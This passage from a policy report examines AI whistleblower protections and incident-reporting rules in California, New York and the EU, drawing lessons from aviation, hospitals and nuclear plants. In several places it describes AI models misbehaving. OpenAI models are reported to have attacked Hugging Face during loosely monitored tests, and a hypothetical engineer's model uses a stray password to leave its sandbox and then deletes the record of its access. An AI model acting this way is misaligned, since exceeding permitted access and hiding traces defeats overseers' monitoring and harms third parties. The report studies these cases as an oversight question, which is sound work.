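On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI a letter about the dismissals. According to Constantin, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers cite The New York Times for this, and they complain that OpenAI left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier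 letter from Casar.

OpenAI's later findings suggest that the two employees had identified a real weakness. The company said in October that it had replayed the attack with its new monitors, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay doesn't prove that better monitoring would have worked in July, because engineers can more easily build a monitor that catches an attack when they already know what it looked like.

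Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished these two people. They reported in time to a recipient with the power to act and apparently got an answer, but their report did not prevent the attack. Protection against retaliation would not have changed that. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked it to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight is in place, and only this second request addresses what seems to have gone wrong here.

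### What cases add to surveys

The cases support some of the fears that employees describe in surveys better than others. Employees' fear of losing their shares had a clear basis at OpenAI until 2024, when the company gave up the agreements behind that fear. Fear of dismissal is harder to assess, because OpenAI disputes the reason for every dismissal described above. The two early warnings give some support to the doubt that anyone will act on a report. Less visible harm to a career, such as losing good assignments, hardly appears in the AI cases, perhaps only because it seldom makes the news.

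Cases also show the order of events and the means a company used, which a survey checklist cannot. A survey could find that employees fear contact with outsiders, but the reports about Signal suggest how a company might discover that contact. These reports could also affect future surveys, because an employee who has read that OpenAI checked its staff's personal phones may not be reassured by AIWI's advice to use a private device.

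Individual cases don't show how often reporting ends badly. Suppose employees at one company raise 200 concerns in a year. The company fixes 150, drops 48 without punishing anyone, and two end in dismissals that reach the press. The public would know only about those two. An employee who relied on the news would greatly overestimate her own risk and learn nothing about the 48 dropped concerns.

Successful reports sometimes leave public evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems. Somebody at OpenAI must have tested the model and told a superior that it had failed, and the company evidently acted on the report, but no public account identifies that person or describes the conversation.

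## The rules on reporting concerns and disclosing incidents

California and the EU already require frontier developers to report some safety incidents to a government, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Nearly every expert in the 2023 survey thought developers should report accidents and near misses. All three jurisdictions require less than that, because most of their reporting duties begin only after someone has been seriously harmed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California's law has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

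| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
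| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents" | The same | "Serious incidents" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
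| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | No routine publication |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What counts in California and New York

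The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
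- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

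Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. The engineer's model deleted the record of its access to the server, which looks like deception meant to evade monitoring, and her test was designed to have it repair software, not to provoke deceit. Even so, her company would have to report the event only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. She might argue that hiding a break-in clearly shows this. A company lawyer might answer that using a stray password to fix a bug is very different from causing 50 deaths. The statute doesn't say how large an increase is material, so the company makes the initial decision on whether the event qualifies.

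The attack on Hugging Face exposed the same gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. LawAI was less certain whether the law applied. Nobody is known to have been injured, and nothing suggests a billion dollars of damage, so the attack would count only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the last clause describes. The law could therefore fail to cover a model that attacked another company without hiding anything from its developer.

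The clause on weights has a similar gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, that clause would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was injured.

New York adopted California's definitions almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, which makes it easier for a company to say that it was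 still investigating.

The Hugging Face attack shows how the difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline could matter. OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the company's models on 27 June 2026, and the main attack began on 8 July. If the law had treated what they saw in June as a critical safety incident, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, eight days before the main attack. A 15-day deadline would have allowed the report to arrive as late as 12 July. Even the earlier report would have helped only if an official had read it quickly and persuaded OpenAI to act, since neither law requires a developer to stop a test after an incident.

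In both states, a first report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer can therefore report an incident before it can explain it, but neither statute requires an explanation later. A developer that later finds the cause "may" file an amended report.

Both acts require every frontier developer to report incidents, including smaller companies that have trained a very large model. However, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined under either act for failing to report.

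### What officials learn and what the public learns

Neither state will publish the reports. California exempts them from its public records law because, in the Legislature's words, they "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Beginning in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will instead produce an annual anonymised summary for the Legislature and the governor, and the attorney general will do the same for reports from employees. So few companies train models of this size that a carefully anonymised summary may reveal little more than the number of incidents. New York's office may also recommend changes to the law, and it can demand further information from developers after an incident.

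Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. If the engineer's employer considered her finding serious enough to include in such an assessment, officials might learn of it even though it wasn't a critical safety incident. These summaries are confidential too.

California's rules may soon become stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026)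 announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. A governor's order can't rewrite a statute, so the Legislature would have to broaden the definition of a critical safety incident.

California has also sued OpenAI. The lawsuit, announced in November in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But California can also bring claims about misleading the public under older consumer laws, so the lawsuit alone doesn't show that SB 53 covers the attack.

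### The EU's serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these as events that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death or serious injury therefore counts, as does unlawful discrimination, which California and New York leave out of their definitions.

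The Act doesn't turn "undue delay" into a number of days for these providers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, does. Companies that sign it promise a first report within:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights
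- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It then sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. The EU therefore gives companies time to investigate but, unlike the two states, requires them to report what they find.

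Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duty in Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs. Signing gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show it in some other way.

As written, the EU's five-day category fits the attack on Hugging Face better than anything in SB 53, but the EU's rules may not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Where the rules apply, fines could be far larger than in the United States. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

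### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whose job includes testing models for danger would have a good claim to be covered. A colleague on the payments team who came across evidence of such a risk by accident would not. Contractors would not be covered either, because the definition includes only employees.

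A covered employee may report if she has reasonable cause to believe either that her company has broken SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk arising from its work puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". The law protects her if she tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR, whose contacts with OpenAI staff were at issue in the dismissals of autumn 2026. The list of protected recipients also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although that office takes incident reports from any member of the public.

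Colleagues who aren't covered still have some protection, because SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations under California's general whistleblower statute. The payments engineer would be protected if she told the authorities that the company had illegally failed to report an incident, but she would have no special protection if she warned them about a danger that broke no rule.

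Several provisions address problems that employees described to AIWI. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanently posted notice or in writing every year, which should reduce the number who don't know where to take a concern. Other provisions at least make reports harder to ignore. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation. They must also share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in the report.

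The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Had these rules applied to a dismissal like that of the OpenAI safety executive in January 2026, the suspicious timing might have been enough to shift the burden of proof to the company. Less visible forms of retaliation would still be hard to prove. A court can also order temporary relief while a case continues. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise be too frightened to report.

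The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Section 740 of New York's general labour law may make up for some of this loss. It already protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if that conduct is legal, and it also covers former employees and many independent contractors. A contractor who tests models in New York may be better protected than one in California, but would not have an anonymous channel or monthly updates.

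In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and people who help them. They may report to an authority without going to their employer first, and the AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. They may also go to the press if an authority has failed to act in time, the danger to the public is imminent, or reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation. None of the US laws described here offers AI staff an equivalent.

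The European protection depends on a breach of law. The engineer might still qualify, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company that ignored her finding might be breaking that duty. Her location could be a bigger obstacle, because the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco who works for an American company can't be confident that any of those laws would protect her from dismissal.

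### Federal bills

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and independent contractors throughout the industry, whatever their job. It would protect reports to a regulator, to Congress or internally about security lapses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and their employers couldn't force them into private arbitration. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters would have to introduce it again.

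Other proposals would override the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state laws for three years. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to combine an override of state laws with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

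If Congress overrode the state laws, incident reporting wouldn't necessarily end. Both states already allow their offices to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. New York would still receive a copy of every report, but California's law allows for a federal rule that sends the state no reports. Employees could lose more. If Congress displaced all of SB 53 without passing its own whistleblower law, they would lose the anonymous channels, the monthly updates and the easier standard of proof.

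### Voluntary exchanges and databases

Voluntary schemes can still cover much of what the laws leave out, such as near misses and hazards that did no harm. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes this information sharing from formal incident reporting and from incident response. Information sharing is continuous and runs in all directions, whereas a report goes one way, after an event that meets a definition. Incident response is the work of containing an incident while it is happening, done mostly by the developer's own technical, legal and security teams. In the engineer's case, closing the hole in the sandbox would be incident response, notifying California would be incident reporting, and warning other developers about stray passwords would be information sharing.

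Requiring companies to report incidents doesn't ensure that anyone has the staff to respond. The Forum also argues that sharing information with other companies should not trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, and it is right that companies would then share less. But if an event meets the legal definition of an incident, the company should have to report it whether or not it has also told its competitors. The Forum's members would benefit from any rule that left this unclear.

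The Forum's six members, which include Amazon and Microsoft, signed their sharing agreement in March 2025. They may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests, safeguards and monitoring. This protects a company that admits a weakness from rivals exploiting it commercially. The Forum says that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, another voluntary scheme, is still only a proposal, and its success would also depend on whether companies contribute findings that embarrass them.

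Anyone can submit an alleged incident to the AI Incident Database, and editors filter the submissions. Wei and Heim consider it and similar databases a good first step but find that they lack companies' support and often the details engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Most of the database's top contributors come from civil society. Wei and Heim contrast this with a US directory of dam failures, which combines material from federal programmes, dam engineers and professional bodies. A database built from news stories and public submissions could record the attack on Hugging Face, but it could include the engineer's case only if somebody leaked it.

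### What nine other industries suggest

In a 2025 study published before either state law existed, Wei and Heim compared how the United States handles incident reports in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their main observation is that a reporting system can help people learn from mistakes or hold companies accountable for them, but rarely does both well. A company that expects a fine for what it reports will report as little as it can. Industries that want both therefore tend to run a separate system for each.

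Mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm, such as deaths in hospitals or aircraft collisions, and goes to a regulator. Some evidence suggests that it works. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. Nothing available for AI comes as close to measuring an effect. The laws may have worked by making companies more careful in advance. But stolen passwords are a familiar problem with known remedies, while a developer that fears having to report a deceptive model may not know how to prevent one.

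The threshold for reporting has to be clear, because companies will use any gap in it. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Car manufacturers facing vague rules on safety defects denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled its cars for the faults it had denied. Companies could make the same kind of argument about SB 53's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law also doesn't mention thefts of model weights that haven't yet led to injury, a gap that resembles the encryption loophole.

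Voluntary channels can collect reports that mandatory ones miss, especially reports of near misses. Wei and Heim report a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt. Having several channels for different groups also helps, because knowledge of incidents is scattered in AI as it is in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others. In the FAA's records of collisions with wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added details to another 7 percent that also came from other sources.

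What people report also depends on who receives the report. Regulators can compel companies to answer, but they can also punish them, and they may prefer not to hear about problems that make their own supervision look weak. An agency with no power to punish wins trust more easily. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, a disaster agency. It can't fine developers, but it may pass reports to other state agencies, and the attorney general can sue. New York's new office is part of a financial regulator, can write rules, and must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general. The EU's AI Office both receives reports and enforces the Act. None of the three has set up a separate channel for developers to report near misses without risking penalties.

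### Aviation's confidential reports

The best-known channel of that kind is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since it began in 1975. NASA runs it for the FAA. Because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, pilots have less reason to fear reporting to it.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, flies at the wrong altitude for a minute and reports it to NASA. NASA removes her name from the report and sends her a dated slip as proof that she filed it. The FAA can't use the report against her, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar, it may still record a violation. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence as long as she filed within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent and she has had no violation in the past five years.

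A pilot is better off reporting her mistake, because the report protects her if somebody else noticed it and does her no harm if nobody did. The immunity doesn't cover pilots who break a rule on purpose or break rules repeatedly, so it doesn't give them licence to fly recklessly.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient was evidently not enough without the industry's support. Frontier AI has the advantage of being so concentrated that the Frontier Model Forum's six members would cover much of the field, whereas rail needed hundreds of companies.

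Wei and Heim still doubt that aviation is a good model for AI. AI developers compete fiercely and keep secret the technical details that others would need in order to learn from an incident. Harm from general-purpose models can occur in any industry, so reports would have to come from many more kinds of people. An AI regulator that cooperated with developers as closely as the FAA does with airlines could end up serving the companies it oversees.

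Pilots and AI engineers who report problems also fear punishment from different sources. A pilot fears that the FAA will take away her licence, so the FAA can reassure her by promising not to. An engineer, who has no licence to lose, fears her employer, and the government can't promise immunity on the employer's behalf. It can only forbid retaliation and let her sue afterwards, as SB 53 does.

Removing an engineer's name from a report would also protect her less than it protects a pilot. Altitude mistakes happen on so many flights that an account of one rarely points to a particular pilot. An account of a model that left its sandbox during a software repair and deleted the record could identify the company to anyone in the field, and the engineer to anyone on her team. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes address the fear of employers by involving labour unions, which help run them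 and can defend a member who reports, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

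## How survey findings can shape reporting rules and company practice

Employees and experts describe several obstacles to reporting, and a rule that removes one can leave the others in place. The table pairs five findings about AI with the measure each supports.

| Finding | Measure | Evidence from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't know the channels | Notices and training | One controlled study, mixed results elsewhere |
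| Staff fear retaliation | An independent or anonymous route | Weak correlations in hospitals, long use in aviation |
| Staff doubt that reports matter | A reasoned reply by a deadline | Fairly consistent for feedback, none for the deadline |
| Staff are unsure what counts | Written examples, and protection for any reasonable belief | A small pilot for examples, none for the legal standard |
| Companies are wary of rivals | A confidential intermediary | Success in aviation, little take-up in rail |

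### What hospitals show about each measure

Most of this evidence comes from hospitals, which have used incident reports since the 1960s. Training has the most direct support. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* examined a safety course for residents, who are doctors in training. Residents at the hospital filed 44 reports in the eight months after the course began, up from 19 in the eight months before, while a comparison group showed no change. But the number of residents who reported anything did not rise significantly, so the extra reports may have come largely from people who were already reporting. An AI company would want its training to reach employees who have not been reporting.

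People who know about a reporting system may not use it. *Understanding Engagement With Incident Reporting Systems Among NHS Healthcare Professionals* surveyed staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and found that most knew about their reporting system, but that routine use was limited. Fewer than one in five respondents had received formal training.

The evidence that fear discourages reporting is weaker. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) compared English hospitals' reporting rates with their staff's answers to the NHS Staff Survey. Hospitals whose staff trusted them to keep reports confidential had slightly higher reporting rates (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hospitals whose staff thought they punished people involved in incidents had slightly lower rates (−0.18). Good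 management may explain both the staff's answers and the reporting rates. In maternity units, *Beyond the report* found that a lack of anonymity discouraged openness, especially about the behaviour of other staff.

At a US government workshop in May 2026, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposed a channel that would remove identifying details from reports by AI engineers and whistleblowers. Nobody appears to have tested such a channel. Removing an engineer's name would not hide her from her own team, but an independent recipient could keep her report from her employer and ask the company about the security of all its sandboxes.

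Hospital staff in several countries describe losing interest in reporting when they never hear back. A nurse quoted in *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African hospitals, saw "no point in me reporting something" without feedback. Some clinicians in *Beyond the report* received generic replies, such as "we are recruiting", that did not address their concern. A company's reply to a report should therefore explain what it checked, what it found, and what it will change or why it will change nothing.

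*Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles. Of the ways an organisation can encourage reports, the articles mentioned feedback most often, followed by a non-punitive policy, but counts of mentions don't show how large the effects are. A company could, in principle, meet California's requirement for monthly updates by repeating that an investigation is continuing. A deadline for answering the report could plausibly help, though this is a guess. But a strict deadline could push a company to close a difficult case too early, so a rule could allow a provisional answer with a date for the final one.

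Nurses are often unsure which events to report, according to Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025) in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*. Their programme trains nurses with two invented incidents, each written up first as a typical report and then as a more informative one. Each nursing unit also concentrates on one type of medication error for a few months, after which its nurses learn what caused the errors and what will change. The pilot showed that the programme was practical and that nurses liked it, but not that it made patients safer. A randomised trial on 20 units was under way when the paper appeared.

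An AI company could write similar examples, such as one about a model that used a password nobody had given it and one about a harmless crash that staff needn't report. A reasonable-belief standard, which protects employees who turn out to be wrong, should also help those who aren't sure, but this is a guess that none of the hospital studies tested. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* suggests adding a body to advise employees on whether they have reasonable cause.

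Hospitals often introduce several measures together, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. In *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, average monthly reports rose from 0.6 to 5.8 after extra education, 8.8 after senior leaders became involved, 12.3 after residents began getting feedback, and 16.6 after a financial incentive. The paper attributes the most significant increase to feedback, but the averages rose more after education and after the incentive. Each measure also came on top of the earlier ones. Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, found only four studies rigorous enough to include in their review. Two showed a significant improvement, but the reviewers could draw no conclusions for practice.

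The case for a confidential intermediary between companies rests mainly on aviation, where NASA plays that role, and on proposals. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers share information about risks and incidents with each other, omitting company names where a report could damage a reputation. To prevent free-riding, only developers that contributed would receive anything. Three of the ten co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would be subject to such a scheme. Because there are so few frontier developers, the others might often guess whose incident an anonymous report described.

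### A staff survey that shows where concerns get lost

A company can find out which measure it needs by following concerns from one stage to the next. Suppose a company surveys all 1,000 of its staff and everyone answers. These figures are invented:

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of those with a concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a concern | 200 | | 100% |
| Knew a channel | 150 | 75% | 75% |
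| Reported | 90 | 60% | 45% |
| Got a reasoned reply | 54 | 60% | 27% |

Fifty people knew of no channel, 60 knew of one but did not use it, and 36 reported without getting a reasoned reply. The largest loss is between knowing of a channel and using it, which more training about channels would not address. If training reached all 50 people who knew of no channel, and they then reported at the same rate as everyone else, reports would rise from 90 to 120, but the number of people who knew of a channel and did not use it would also rise, from 60 to 80.

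The company therefore needs to ask the 60 why they did not report. If most feared retaliation, it should consider an independent reporting route. If most expected nothing to happen, the 36 reports that got no reply may be part of the reason, because employees hear from colleagues what happened to earlier reports.

The percentages are out of the 200 people who saw a concern, because the other 800 had nothing to report. Out of all 1,000 staff, the reporting rate would be only 9 percent, and it could fall even as reporting improved. If 100 people saw a concern the next year and 60 reported it, the rate among all staff would drop to 6 percent, while the rate among people with a concern would rise from 45 to 60 percent.

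This base includes only people who recognised a danger. If written examples taught staff what to look for, 300 might notice a concern and 135 report it. Reports would have risen by half, but the reporting rate would still be 45 percent and the company might be no more dangerous than before. To measure recognition separately, the survey could describe the same few invented incidents to all 1,000 employees every year and ask which ones they would report.

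A regulator could track incidents through a company in much the same way. Suppose a developer logs 40 incidents in a year, decides that 10 meet the legal definition, and reports 8 of those on time. The two late or missing reports are the obvious failure, but the regulator might learn more by having an outside auditor check a sample of the other 30 incidents, because the company itself decided that they didn't qualify.

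### Why a rise in reports can be good news

A rise in internal reports does not necessarily mean that a company has become more dangerous. The business researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the internal whistleblowing systems of more than 900 companies. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), they report that companies whose systems were one standard deviation more active (roughly, a typical difference between companies) had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. If reports simply reflected the amount of wrongdoing, they explain, companies with more reports should face more lawsuits.

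The study found no sign that more active internal whistleblowing systems led to more reports to regulators. Another version, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, covers nearly two million internal reports and also links more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

One explanation is that managers used the reports to fix problems early. But companies with active reporting systems also tended to be more profitable and better governed, which could explain why they faced fewer lawsuits. The reports covered problems such as theft and harassment, which managers understand much better than they understand a deceptive model.

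Raw counts of incident reports can be misleading. According to Howell and colleagues, English hospitals filed about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005, when the national system was new, and nearly 1.1 million in a single year by 2013. Hospitals had obviously not become many times more dangerous. Those that reported more had neither higher nor lower death rates, and the researchers advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

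A rise in reports is more reassuring if other measures suggest that incidents haven't become more common. If reports went from 90 to 150 while the number of serious incidents caught by automated monitors stayed at 10, better reporting would be the most likely explanation. If the number caught rose to 30, the company should worry that serious incidents were becoming more common.

### Safety-culture surveys in hospitals and nuclear plants

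Hospitals and nuclear operators already survey their staff about safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that affect how safely people work. The term came into use after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Managers use the scores to find weak points, ideally before anyone is hurt, and repeat the surveys to track changes.

One widely used hospital questionnaire covers 12 topics, including teamwork, communication and how managers respond to mistakes. *Healthcare Professional's Perception of Patient Safety* (Okuyama, Galvao and Silva, 2018) combined 59 studies that used it, with answers from 755,415 people. "Nonpunitive response to errors" scored lowest. Fear of blame is evidently common even in a profession with decades of experience with incident reports.

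Higher safety culture scores usually go with better outcomes for patients. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies, 76 percent of which linked higher scores to less harm to patients. One study surveyed staff at 20 Norwegian hospitals in three successive years and linked lower scores to more deaths within seven days of admission. In another, emergency departments with higher scores did not have fewer preventable injuries, but they caught more errors before they reached a patient. The quality of the studies varied, and a 2013 analysis that pooled ten earlier studies found no significant link. The 76 percent may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a link.

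The US nuclear regulator wants every plant to have a "safety conscious work environment", which *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* defines as one where employees can raise concerns with their managers and the regulator without fear of retaliation. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a 2010 survey that included questions about this. Nearly every US nuclear site provided a list of its staff and long-term contractors, and the survey team invited about 100 randomly chosen people from each. Of the 6,333 people invited, 3,031 (48 percent) answered, from 63 sites.

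Sites with higher scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year and the next. They also had fewer complaints to the regulator in the following year, perhaps because staff trusted their own managers to deal with problems. The scores had no significant link to the rate of workplace accidents. The researchers compared the overall score with 11 performance measures in each of two years. Of the 22 correlations, 13 were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so the scores accounted for 7 to 21 percent of the variation between sites on those measures.

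This is good evidence that staff surveys can detect real differences between workplaces. But Morrow and colleagues used only one round of the survey, so they couldn't tell whether a good culture prevents problems or whether problems at a plant make its staff answer more negatively. They also note that no established score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. The Future of Life Institute's target, that 70 percent of staff should feel able to raise concerns without fear, is therefore a judgement, so a company's change from year to year may be more informative than whether it meets the target.

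The nuclear survey also shows that questions about people's own sense of responsibility are best avoided, since almost everyone claims to be responsible. Staff gave an average of 6.5 out of 7 to statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and these answers had little connection with how plants performed. Questions about how colleagues and managers behave revealed more.

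Researchers couldn't easily repeat this work with frontier developers, because there are too few of them. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant, but with six companies it would have to exceed 0.8. Researchers could instead compare teams within a company, if the teams were large enough to keep respondents anonymous.

### Objections to basing rules on surveys

Survey support for a rule doesn't show that the rule would work. Employees can reliably report whether they knew about a reporting channel or received a reply, but neither they nor experts can know in advance whether a new law would prevent accidents. Surveys can identify a problem, and trials can then test whether a measure solves it. For example, a company could introduce a deadline for replying to reports in a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare them with the rest after a year. Regulators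 can rarely run such trials on whole companies, but they can introduce a rule in stages and set a date to review it.

Disclosure could also reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. Kolt and colleagues propose letting developers give technical details only to government bodies, and limiting the most dangerous findings to the officials who need them. This addresses most of the objection, though officials can still leak what they receive.

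The same paper warns that a duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing thoroughly. It suggests protecting companies from legal liability for what they report and penalising those that misreport. These measures would encourage honest reporting, but a company could still avoid bad news by not looking for it, so a duty to disclose works best when companies are also required to test.

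Easy reporting will bring false alarms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which rewards people who report financial misconduct, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. A tip can be accurate without leading to an award, so the rest weren't necessarily false. Still, a team of 30 to 50 people had to sort through them, roughly 500 to 830 tips each. According to the study, the number of false reports matters less than whether the office wrongly acts on them, so it recommends generous staffing.

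A false alarm inside an AI company takes up a few hours of an expert's time, while missing a real warning could be far worse. The 90 reports in the invented company come to fewer than two a week. A large volume of reports can still make the important ones easy to miss. Seferian and colleagues note that hospitals typically receive thousands of reports a year, many of them about similar, low-risk problems, while staff underreport the more dangerous ones. A company should sort reports by possible severity when they arrive, and should not set staff a target for how many to file.

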